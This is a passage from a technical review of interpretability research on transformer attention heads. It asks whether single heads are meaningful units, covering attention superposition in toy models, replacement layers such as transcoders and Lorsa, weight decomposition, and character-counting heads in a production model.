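|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +6 for "4" | 0 | nothing | +6 for "4" |
| 3 … 1 | +6 for "4" | 1 | −6 for "4" | 0 |
| 0 … 2 | +6 for "5" | 0 | nothing | +6 for "5" |
| 3 … 2 | +6 for "5" | 2 | −6 for "5" | 0 |

With a vocabulary of ten tokens, a logit of 6 for the answer and 0 for every other token gives the answer a probability of about 98%. When the two heads cancel out, every token has a probability of 10%.

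The first head's OV matrix suggests the rule "4 follows 1", and the second head's suggests "4 does not follow 1". Both rules are false, since 1 alone is no evidence for or against 4. Neither matrix promotes or suppresses any token in response to the trigger token, 0. The trigger affects the output only because the second head gives it a higher attention score than the current token.

The usual experiments can mislead here too. On a text that contains 0, direct logit attribution attributes the prediction entirely to the first head, and ablating the second head changes nothing. But without the second head, the model would predict 4 after every 1. A researcher who tested only texts where the rule applies would miss this and conclude that the second head is irrelevant.

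The algebra shows what the pair computes. Let $w$ be the first head's output, and let $p$ be the attention that the second head gives to the trigger. The second head writes $-(1-p)\,w$, so the total is

$$w - (1-p)\,w = p\,w$$

The result is the product of the answer that goes with the current token and the attention paid to an earlier token. The second head's OV matrix can't produce it alone, because the matrix acts only on the tokens the head attends to.

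Anthropic notes that models trained on this task are less tidy, with the rules divided among their heads. *Gated Attention Blocks*, from a 2023 training program for alignment researchers, reports a similar result in a four-head model trained on five of these rules. Single heads encoded four of the rules, while the fifth was spread over all four heads. A rule counted as encoded by a single head only if the model still predicted the right answer when the researchers zeroed any combination of the other heads.

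They then trained a replacement layer with eight heads to reproduce the original layer's output. They multiplied each attention weight by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and added a penalty to discourage several heads from being active on the same pair of positions. In the new layer, each of the five rules had its own head. The new layer is useful if one only needs a readable layer with the same outputs, but it is weaker evidence about the original, since they didn't check in detail whether the two layers work the same way inside. They also didn't compare it with an ordinary eight-head layer, so it is unclear how much the gates contributed.

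### The dispute over superposition

Before the two-head solution was known, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed a different interpretation of these models, in which attention heads exhibit superposition. In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which works as long as few of them are active at once. When the training data contained more incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, each trigram was spread over at least two heads. Anthropic took this as a reason for caution about studying any head in isolation.

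The July result undermined the argument from numbers. If two heads can handle many of these rules without error, having more rules than heads doesn't mean the model has run out of heads. The researchers said they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description.

Whether the two heads store functions in superposition depends on what counts as a function. If each skip-trigram is a function, two heads can store dozens. If the functions are "promote the answer for the current token" and "cancel it unless 0 is present", there are two functions for two heads, and nothing is in superposition. The second count seems better because it describes the algorithm. Under either count, analyzing the heads in isolation is misleading, because each OV matrix suggests a false rule.

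Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* described a model that comes closer to real superposition. The researchers created five artificial heads, each with a random, fixed OV matrix, and gave them random attention patterns on every example. Both the patterns and the OV matrices were sparse (mostly zeros). A model with only two heads was trained to reproduce the sum of the five heads' outputs, with negative values in the sum set to zero. It did so by learning a two-by-five matrix of mixing weights and using it to blend the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

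If $m_a$ is the pair of mixing weights for artificial head $a$, the two merged heads produce

$$\sum_{a,b} (m_a \cdot m_b)\, A^a\, W^b x$$

where $A^a$ is one head's pattern and $W^b$ is another's OV matrix. The terms with $a = b$ are the five functions the model is supposed to perform. All the others are errors that combine one head's pattern with another's OV matrix. In two dimensions, five vectors can't all be at right angles, so some errors are unavoidable. If the vectors formed a regular pentagon of length 1, for example, neighbors would interfere with a strength of 0.31 and the rest with −0.81. Sparsity makes this tolerable, because most of the error terms are zero on any given example.

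Plotted as points, the five pairs of weights formed a geometric arrangement like those in earlier models of superposition in neurons. When the OV matrices were dense, signs of superposition tended to disappear. This model is a much clearer case of more functions than heads, but it differs considerably from a transformer. It receives the five correct patterns as input and can mix them freely, even with negative weights. A real head must compute its pattern from queries and keys, and the softmax makes every attention weight positive. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread later reported significant evidence of attention superposition in real language models.

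#### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

The skip-trigram tasks are difficult because one earlier token has to produce different outputs at different positions. In 2023, Greenspan and Wynroe proposed a case they called OV-coherent superposition, where the difficulty lies in the earlier tokens. The text contains two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, some irrelevant tokens, and a final 0, where the model has to name the pair of signal tokens. There are ten possible pairs, counting repeats such as (3, 3). The right answer depends on both signal tokens, but a head that attends to one of them reads only that one.

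Their trained model had one layer and two heads, each with a strict order of priority. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order, so the heads always covered both signal tokens. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which it would do only if there were no 2. It therefore promotes (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, and promotes (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4), so (3, 4) is the only pair that both heads promote.

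The objection is that one head can do all of this. It can attend equally to both signal tokens, with each token adding 2 to the score of every pair that contains it, or 3 to the pair in which it appears twice. For a text with 3 and 4, the total is 4 for (3, 4), 3 for (3, 3) and (4, 4), and at most 2 for any other pair. For a text with two 3s, (3, 3) gets 6 and the next highest pairs get 4. The softmax averaging halves all these numbers without changing their order. The table of additions has rank 4, so a head with four dimensions is enough, and the heads in the model had five.

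One of the two researchers later accepted this and agreed that a distributed solution isn't enough to show superposition in the strict sense. However, two heads with a single dimension each could also solve the task perfectly, and the simple one-head solution isn't available in that case. The model with five dimensions per head still learned the two-head scheme, so a task that needs only one head can evidently end up divided between two.

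### Minimal models for indirect object identification

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) asked how few heads a model needs if it is trained only on this task. The training sequences used symbols instead of sentences: a start token, two names, a repeat of one of them, a marker, and the other name as the answer. Six names gave 60 possible sequences. The models had an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or layer normalization.

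With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. The head attended about equally to both and copied both. Splitting the same eight dimensions between two heads, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged, brought accuracy to 100%.

Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions for the correct name $c$ and the incorrect name $w$. The first head's output was closest to their sum and the second's was closest to their difference, so the total is roughly

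$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

This resembles the second of the two ways to copy Mary and John. The first head doesn't distinguish between the names, so the contrast comes from the second. The division isn't perfect, because the second head's output also points partly along the sum.

Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the repeated name's last occurrence and to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. That would be surprising in a one-layer model, because the query always comes from the same marker and each name's score depends only on the name and its position. The ratio between the weights on the first two names must therefore be the same in "Mary John Mary" and "Mary John John", even though the unrepeated name is John in the first and Mary in the second.

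Averaging over names can still produce the reported pattern. Suppose one name has a score of 2, another has a score of 0, and the third position adds 1 to the score of whatever name is there. Averaged over both assignments of the names, and ignoring the other tokens, the non-repeated name gets a weight of 0.35 and the first occurrence of the repeated name gets 0.17, because a repeated name with a high score draws much of the attention to its second position. The average map would make the head look as if it detects repetition, which its scores can't do. In a single layer, the information that a name repeats can come only from the weighted sums of what the heads read.

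Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, in which the second head used the first head's output. Removing that output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, removing it from the values by 93%, and removing it from the keys by 27%. With the same task and number of heads, the one-layer model therefore added the outputs of two parallel heads, while the two-layer model composed its heads. Without position information, the one-layer model reached only about 70% accuracy, and its two heads had similar patterns.

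Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models learn many tasks at once. This is plausible, but the small models solve a much easier problem. The repeated name always appears in the same place. Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model would handle new names.

### Independent computations that share heads

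In all these examples, several heads share one computation. A single head can also perform several computations, and the clearest evidence for this comes from tasks where theory specifies what the attention layer has to compute.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on the output of a simple random process. The process has three hidden states, each of which favors one of three tokens, and at every step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$. To predict the next token, a model has to estimate the current state. The best method updates the estimate one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all the tokens at once. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out the nearest equivalent, in which every earlier token contributes an independent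 correction. The correction from a token $n$ places back is multiplied by

$$\lambda^n, \quad \text{where } \lambda = 1 - 3x$$

For $x = 0.15$, each token has 0.55 times the influence of the one after it. The trained head's attention weights closely followed this decay and hardly depended on which tokens were in the text. Its OV matrix mapped the three tokens to the corners of a triangle, one for each hidden state. This head is a very good unit of explanation, since theory predicts both its attention pattern and its output.

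If $x$ is greater than one third, $\lambda$ is negative, and a token's influence changes sign with every step. One head can't reproduce this, because its attention weights are positive and its OV matrix transforms a token the same way at any distance. Two heads can do it if one attends to tokens at even distances and the other, with the opposite OV matrix, attends to tokens at odd distances. Piotrowski and colleagues likewise describe this kind of influence as a sum of specialized heads' outputs.

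*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) ran several such processes in parallel. Each token in the training data encoded the outputs of five processes, or factors, but the model received only the combined token. The trained transformers still represented each factor in its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. They did so even when the factors weren't fully independent and keeping them apart made predictions worse.

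*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, found that each factor need not have its own heads. The theory fixes only the total contribution of all heads to a factor's subspace. Some heads specialized in one factor, some combined with others to serve one factor, and some contributed to several factors. How the heads divided the factors depended on the factors' decay rates, the number of heads and the course of training.

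A small calculation shows how two heads can share two computations. Suppose one factor needs weights that shrink by 0.7 per step and the other needs weights that shrink by 0.3. Heads A and B have the unnormalized patterns in the table. Head A's OV matrix carries the first factor with strength 1.5 and the second with strength −0.5, and head B's has these strengths swapped.

| Tokens back | Head A | Head B | First factor: 1.5A − 0.5B | Second factor: 1.5B − 0.5A |
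|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.190 | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.106 | 0.343 | 0.027 |

Neither head's pattern shrinks at a constant rate, and nothing in either pattern alone matches the process. The weighted sums, however, are exactly right for both factors.

The workshop paper introduces a measure for this purpose, called effective subspace attention. It combines the heads' attention patterns with how their OV matrices route information into a given subspace, and yields a single number for the contribution to that subspace. In simplified form, for factor $f$ and a pair of positions $i$ and $j$,

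$$E^f_{ij} = \sum_h c^h_f\, A^h_{ij}$$

where $c^h_f$ is the strength with which head $h$ carries the factor. The last two columns of the table are values of $E^f_{ij}$. According to the paper, the measure recovers regular patterns that theory predicts even when the individual attention maps are unreadable.

Sharing heads between factors can also reduce the number of heads needed. If one factor has a rate of 0.5 and the other −0.5, one head for even distances and one for odd distances can handle both factors. The first factor uses the sum of the two heads' outputs, and the second uses their difference. Both heads then update both factors, even though the factors have separate subspaces. Finding separate features in the residual stream therefore does not guarantee that separate heads update them.

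These results depend on knowing the factors and their subspaces. In a language model, an analyst would first have to find the right subspaces and would have no theoretical curve to compare the totals with.

### Bracket languages and the limits of local inspection

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied mathematically how much of a model's function can be inferred from a single attention pattern or weight matrix. They call a method myopic if it examines only individual components.

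The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model needs the type of the last bracket that is still open. The textbook method keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. A head that did this in an interpretable way would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

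Wen and colleagues proved that correct models need nothing of the kind. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. Let $o$ and $c$ be the resulting vectors for an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the vectors for any two closing brackets that act as queries. Under minor conditions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy

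$$(q_1 - q_2)^\top W_{QK}\,(o - c) = 0$$

The gap between the two partners' scores must be the same for every query. This requirement is called the balance condition. It is also sufficient, in the sense that when it holds, a suitable model can predict perfectly with the right choice of its remaining weights.

The proof inserts the same matched pair into a text again and again. Matched pairs have no bearing on which bracket comes next. If the pair's two contributions to the attention output didn't cancel, they would grow with every copy. This architecture rescales the attention output to a standard size, so eventually the inserted pairs would drown out everything else, including the bracket that is still open. An optimal model must therefore have

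$$e^{s(q,o)}\, W_{OV}\, o + e^{s(q,c)}\, W_{OV}\, c = 0$$

apart from a component that the normalization removes anyway. This constrains what each pair contributes through attention and values together, and leaves the attention pattern itself very free.

A model can generate correctly matched brackets even with completely uniform attention, where the pattern is the same for every text and contains no information about the brackets. If every attention score is zero, the OV matrix only has to give each closing bracket the opposite value to its opening bracket. After "( [ ]", the two square brackets cancel and only "(" is left, so the MLP can allow ")" as the closing bracket. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer model with uniform attention can generate Dyck languages of any length, and models they trained with attention fixed in this way were over 99% accurate.

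A second theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal on texts of a limited length $N$. Inserting a matched pair must still have little effect, with a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

#### What training produced

Wen and colleagues tested whether training actually finds correct solutions with unreadable patterns. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on brackets of two types, nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns didn't resemble a stack. The researchers also compared 40 training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, measuring the sum of squared differences between two runs' patterns on the same text. This difference averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

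When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. The theorem covers this setting, so training used little of the freedom that the theorem allows there. The pattern still changed with the learning rate and the choice of code. Much of the variation in the ordinary models probably came from differences in what the first layer passed on. Each layer had only one head, so none of the variation came from dividing work between parallel heads.

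A measure based on matched pairs was more informative than the patterns. Models with larger violations of the balance condition did worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the length they were trained on. A training penalty that reduced the violations improved accuracy on these long texts.

An attention pattern can also look meaningful without helping the model do its task. In transformers trained to copy a bracket sequence, some heads attended mainly to closing brackets, which is no help in copying. The residual stream already carries each token at its own position, so the model could solve the task without those heads.

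#### What one weight matrix can't reveal

The third theorem concerns weights. Given any transformer with $L$ layers, one can with high probability approximate it by pruning a much wider random transformer with $4L$ layers (setting some of its individual weights to zero). So for any two such targets, however different, and any one weight matrix in the random model, there are two pruned versions that approximate the two targets but have identical entries in that matrix, and inspecting that matrix alone can't distinguish them.

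The result is rigorous but weaker than it may sound. Only some of the random model's layers reproduce the target's computation, and the others pass their input on unchanged. The proof relies on being able to put these idle layers anywhere, so the matrix that the two models share can belong to a layer that does nothing in either. Ablating that layer would quickly show that it is idle. The theorem also concerns pruned random networks, and trained networks may not resemble them.

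So the theorems show that a single pattern or matrix isn't guaranteed to reveal a model's function, though many heads in trained language models could still be readable. Wen and colleagues say their results don't conflict with circuit studies, which trace how the parts of a particular model work together. They extend their conclusion to larger models by pointing out that extra width and depth can only add to the set of correct solutions. This doesn't show which of those solutions training finds on natural text, a question they identify for further work.

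## Functions spread across heads in trained language models

In small models, an attention layer can divide its work among heads in ways that make it misleading to study one head alone. Testing whether language models trained on ordinary text do the same requires more than checking whether several heads take part in one function. If ten heads all copy names, an analyst could still learn what they do by examining one of them. In attention superposition, by contrast, a layer stores more functions than it has heads, so an analyst who examines one head may see only fragments of several functions.

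Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a second network to reproduce an attention layer using thousands of small units, only a few of which can be active at once. They then check whether each unit corresponds to a single head in the original layer.

### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several such experiments at Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from 2025. They ask readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

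The researchers first trained an attention layer with many more heads than the original layer to imitate the original's output. A penalty favored low-rank heads. Some of the new heads implemented single skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the researchers suspected that they hadn't trained the layer well.

They had more success with multi-token transcoders. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which handles one token at a time, this version also moves information between tokens, in three steps:

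1. At each position $j$, it calculates how strongly each feature $f$ is active there, $a_f(j)$, much as a sparse autoencoder does.
2. It moves the feature to later positions. Each feature has a learned mixing weight $m_{fh}$ for every head $h$ in the original layer, and the transcoder blends the heads' attention patterns in those proportions.
3. At the destination, it writes the feature's own direction $d_f$, scaled by the strength that arrived.

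The output at position $i$ is therefore

$$y_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h m_{fh}\, A^h_{ij} \Big)\, a_f(j)$$

Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 at "Potter" and a mixing weight of 0.5 for each of two heads. If those heads attend to "Potter" with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the feature arrives with a strength of $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 3 = 2.1$. Mixing weights can be negative. The attention patterns come from the original model, so the method can't explain why a head attends where it does.

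Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several features often had nearly the same mixing weights.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature kept only its largest mixing weight, so that a single head had to move it. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret, because they more often linked apparently unrelated tokens. They call the result a "moderate update" toward attention superposition.

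It seems right to call the single-head version's disadvantage "moderate". This version is a restricted form of the full one, so it was almost certain to do somewhat worse. The size of the disadvantage is informative, but near-duplicate heads would increase it. Suppose two induction heads both copy "Potter", and each attends to it more strongly than the other in some texts. One feature with two mixing weights can describe the pair. A feature restricted to one head gets the strength wrong whenever the two attention patterns differ. Correcting the error takes a second feature, even though either head would be easy to interpret alone.

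The links between unrelated tokens are better evidence, because they suggest that one head's pattern contains traces of other functions, which blending several patterns can cancel out. But a head that performed several unrelated functions by itself would produce the same links. Running the comparison on a small model built so that each head works alone would show how large a penalty to expect without superposition.

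### Value vectors from two layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for functions that span more than one layer. They joined the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4 of the 18-layer model end to end and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. They trained a second autoencoder on layer 10 in the same way, and a third on both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these contained the clearest induction heads.

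The joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate autoencoders combined to reach the same error. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

The halving could also have a simpler explanation. The residual stream carries much of the same information through both layers, so the values in each may well encode "this token is a surname". Two separate autoencoders would each need a feature for this, while a joint one would need only one. If the two layers' values contained exactly the same features, the joint autoencoder would need exactly half as many, even if the heads attended to different places for unrelated reasons, because value vectors don't depend on where a head attends. The experiment is good evidence that heads in different layers read similar information, but much weaker evidence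 that they share functions.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement layer that learns its own attention patterns. They call it Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction, $w_v^h$, at the positions it attends to, and writes one direction, $w_o^h$, at the current position:

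$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, (w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad y_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

At each token, only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute. He and colleagues trained Lorsa to reproduce the output of every attention layer in two models.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
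| Lorsa heads active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

An original layer in Pythia-160M can write in up to 768 directions at each token. Lorsa has about 6,000 directions available but uses 64 at a time.

The query and key side of a Lorsa head is much less simple. When He and colleagues gave Lorsa heads fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads, performance dropped sharply. They therefore kept the full number of dimensions and had groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one set of query and key weights. They acknowledge that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on its output.

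#### What Lorsa heads do

Lorsa recovered many known types of head, including induction heads, name movers and copy suppression heads. Its heads are narrower, with separate ones in Pythia-160M performing induction for the word "you", last names and Italian text. In a version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, He and colleagues also report induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens.

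Researchers found a family of heads for arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B. For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way.

To measure how easy Lorsa heads are to interpret, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each head from its strongest examples and then predict its behavior on other text. They compared the scores with those of features from same-sized sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. Across 24 comparisons in Pythia-160M, Lorsa did significantly better in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads are therefore about as interpretable as autoencoder features. The comparison didn't include the original heads, so it doesn't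 show that Lorsa heads are easier to interpret than those.

Lorsa has since become part of a practical tool. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa heads with MLP transcoders to trace circuits in Qwen3-1.7B. It also lists, for each Lorsa head, the pairs of query and key features that make the head attend from one position to another.

#### How many original heads each one draws on

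He et al. estimated how much of each Lorsa head's output comes from each original head in Pythia-160M. About half of the Lorsa heads took at least 90% of their output from one original head. Another quarter needed two heads to reach 90%, and the rest needed three or more. There was no clear trend across layers. Elsewhere the paper gives a lower figure of about 25% for the share of Lorsa heads that draw on several original heads.

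Even the higher figure isn't a count of functions in superposition, because the estimates are averages over more than a million tokens. A unit that comes from one head in some texts and from another head in others also counts as shared. Heads can also share a unit and still be interpretable. For example, the induction unit for "you" comes about equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, and He and colleagues found that both perform induction.

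One of their side experiments supports studying single heads, because Lorsa explained almost as much variance with the original heads' attention patterns, used one at a time, as with patterns it learned for itself. They copied the original heads' query and key weights into Lorsa and froze them, so every Lorsa head had to use the attention pattern of one original head. The share of variance left unexplained rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. This increase is hard to compare with the penalty in Jermyn and colleagues' experiment, because Jermyn and colleagues held the error constant and counted features, and a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of features.

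The number of functions counted this way also depends on what counts as a function, as in the skip-trigram models. Luger and colleagues point out that methods with one-dimensional outputs, including Lorsa and multi-token transcoders, split broad behaviors such as copying into many units, although it might be better to treat each behavior as a single unit. A layer with two induction heads seems to have more functions than heads only if induction for "you" and induction for Italian count separately.

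### Decomposing the weights

Researchers at the company Goodfire took a different approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which appeared in April 2026. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits the model's own weights into parts instead of training new units to imitate a layer. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

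Each part $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

For each token, a separate network predicts how necessary every part of the model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then removes the unnecessary parts, completely or partially, and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. Some removals are random, and others are adversarial, chosen by an optimizer that searches for the most damaging ones. Further penalties keep the number of necessary parts low.

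The adversarial step guards against explanations that work only by coincidence. If two parts cancel each other out on some text, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, which might suggest that neither matters. But removing only one changes the prediction, so the method has to count both as necessary.

The Goodfire team applied this method to a model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The decomposition has about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 are necessary at each token. When the researchers kept only the parts with some predicted importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The protection against harmful removals is also limited. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps. The decomposition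 is therefore a fairly rough account of the model, though it covers all the attention and MLP weight matrices at once.

#### Parts with weight in every head

The method stacks the query weights of all six heads into one matrix and splits that matrix into parts. It does the same for keys. The vector $u_c$ of a query part therefore has 768 numbers, 128 for each head. If the part belonged to only one head, the numbers for the other five would be zero.

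The model's second layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts. None is confined to a single head, and most have some weight in all six. The Goodfire team calls this weak evidence for computations that span heads, since a part can have weight in a head without having much effect there.

They then looked for a function that these parts perform together. Head 1.1 attends mainly to the previous token, but several other heads in the second layer also attend to it substantially. The largest query part is necessary at 96.7% of tokens and the largest key part at 99.8%. Their weights interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones, both in head 1.1 and in other heads.

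Ablating this query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query part had no distinguishable effect. Calculations on individual prompts also showed that, without the interaction between the two parts, attention to recent tokens disappeared from every head where it had been strong or moderate.

The heads appear to use previous-token attention to move different information. Their value-output matrices read from subspaces that overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. The Goodfire team suggests that the layer may spread this attention over several heads to copy more information than one head could.

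A related pair of parts combines the same query part with a different key part and makes heads attend to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. It makes head 1.4 attend to boundaries many tokens back, heads 1.0 and 1.5 to boundaries a few tokens back, and head 1.2 only weakly to very recent ones.

### No confirmed example yet

In May 2026, a month after the Goodfire paper, Luger and colleagues wrote in *HeadVis* that they suspect some functions are spread across heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn is an author of both *HeadVis* and the earlier update, which reported significant evidence of superposition. The two statements are compatible because the earlier evidence compares the average performance of replacement networks, whereas Luger and colleagues want one specific behavior that someone has worked out in detail.

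Their demanding standard requires a behavior that is difficult to interpret from any one head but becomes clear when an analyst looks at a few heads that attend between the same tokens. They would also like to see a function hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. Such a function would be easy to miss, because researchers usually label a head by the examples that activate it most strongly.

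The previous-token result doesn't meet this standard. Head 1.1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and its role is visible from its average attention pattern alone, even on random text. The Goodfire paper doesn't claim otherwise. It reserves the term "superposition" for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads they spread them over, and it says this might not happen in general.

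The ablation is also less surprising than it first appears. The researchers removed the query part from all six heads at once, because their decomposition treats it as one part. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing it only from head 1.1 could not have changed where the others attend. The equation for attention scores shows what the heads have in common. This model uses rotary position encoding, and at a distance of $n$ tokens the two parts contribute

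$$s^h(n) \;\propto\; (u_q^h)^\top R^{\,n}\, u_k^h$$

to the score in head $h$. Here $u_q^h$ and $u_k^h$ are the 128 numbers that belong to that head, and $R^{\,n}$ is the rotation for that distance. What the heads share is the pair of directions that they read from the residual stream. How their attention changes with distance depends on each head's own numbers, so every head can have a different curve. An analyst could plot the six curves separately and describe each head correctly.

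Heads that share an input signal can still be treated as units when explaining attention. Franco and colleagues found that in Pythia-160M, a few directions in a single head's weights are typically enough to explain why it attends more to one token than another. That explanation can still be correct if other heads respond to the same directions.

#### Whether sparsity favors shared parts

The training method may itself encourage parts that span heads, because it rewards using as few parts as possible. Suppose all six heads use a query signal that is present at every token. As a single part, the signal adds about 0.97 to the average number of necessary parts. If the method split it into six parts, one for each head, and each was necessary as often as the single part, they would add about 5.8. Splitting would reduce the count only if the six parts were necessary, on average, at fewer than about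 16% of tokens. An additional penalty on frequently used parts doesn't change this, because all six would incur it.

Each part has a single direction, so the method can merge the signals only if the heads read the same direction. This can easily happen with a signal that hardly changes from token to token, because every head that needs a constant input can read it from the same place. Six heads with entirely separate roles could therefore share a part. The previous-token query part, which is necessary almost everywhere, may be an example.

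Despite the bias, some parts spread unevenly across heads. One query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It interacts with one key part for "it" and another for words such as "there", so the model can detect phrases like "it is" and "there are". Most of the query part's weight is in head 1.3, with some in head 1.5 and a negligible amount in the other four. This function is much more specific than attending to the previous token, and it is also more concentrated in one head.

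The number of parts in use also stays at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 when the researchers vary the number available from half to four times the usual number. (This count uses a stricter definition than the figure of about 10,000.) The method therefore doesn't add parts simply because more are available. But it could still be consistently biased toward merging heads, even though the number of parts is stable.

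A more direct check would be to train a second decomposition in which each query and key part may have weight in only one head, and then compare the two at equal accuracy. Jermyn and colleagues made the equivalent comparison with transcoders. Research on MLPs shows why such baselines matter. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders also changed its predictions substantially more than replacing them with any of the versions built from the original neurons. Learned units can therefore seem new when much of what they describe was already visible in the original ones.

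### Heads that cooperate without superposition

In one well-studied computation, each attention head involved has a clear role, but none performs the whole computation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the usual line width, and estimate whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens, not characters, so it can't read the count directly from its input. Even so, it could predict line breaks in the right places by the third line at every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

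#### Counting the characters

The count begins in the first layer. For a certain number of tokens after a line break, a counting head attends only to that break. It then begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, until the break is out of its range. At each stage, the head writes an estimate of the line's length. If a head attends only to the break for 5 tokens and then covers up to 10 more, and tokens average four characters, it writes an estimate of about $5 \times 4 = 20$ characters while it attends to the break and about $15 \times 4 = 60$ characters once it no longer does. It also adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

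One such head gives only a rough estimate, but different heads have different ranges. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

The heads also combine geometrically. In the residual stream, the counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, which keeps nearby counts distinguishable without requiring very long vectors. Each first-layer head's average output lies almost along a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs forms a curve, which the second-layer heads then sharpen.

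#### Detecting the end of the line

Earlier layers record the line width at the line break. Later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with this width. A boundary head's query and key weights rotate the representations of the two quantities so that they match when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full. The offset between the matched quantities is fixed, so the same head works for lines of any width.

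The model uses sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues studied most closely, head 0's output changes most when there are 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters left, head 1's between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. Head 0's output is similar at 5 and 17 characters left, so the model could not distinguish the two with that head alone. The sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with a separate, evenly spaced point for each number of characters left.

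Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses this curve. Ablating its two dimensions had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the information about how many characters remained also let them control whether the model predicted a line break or the next word.

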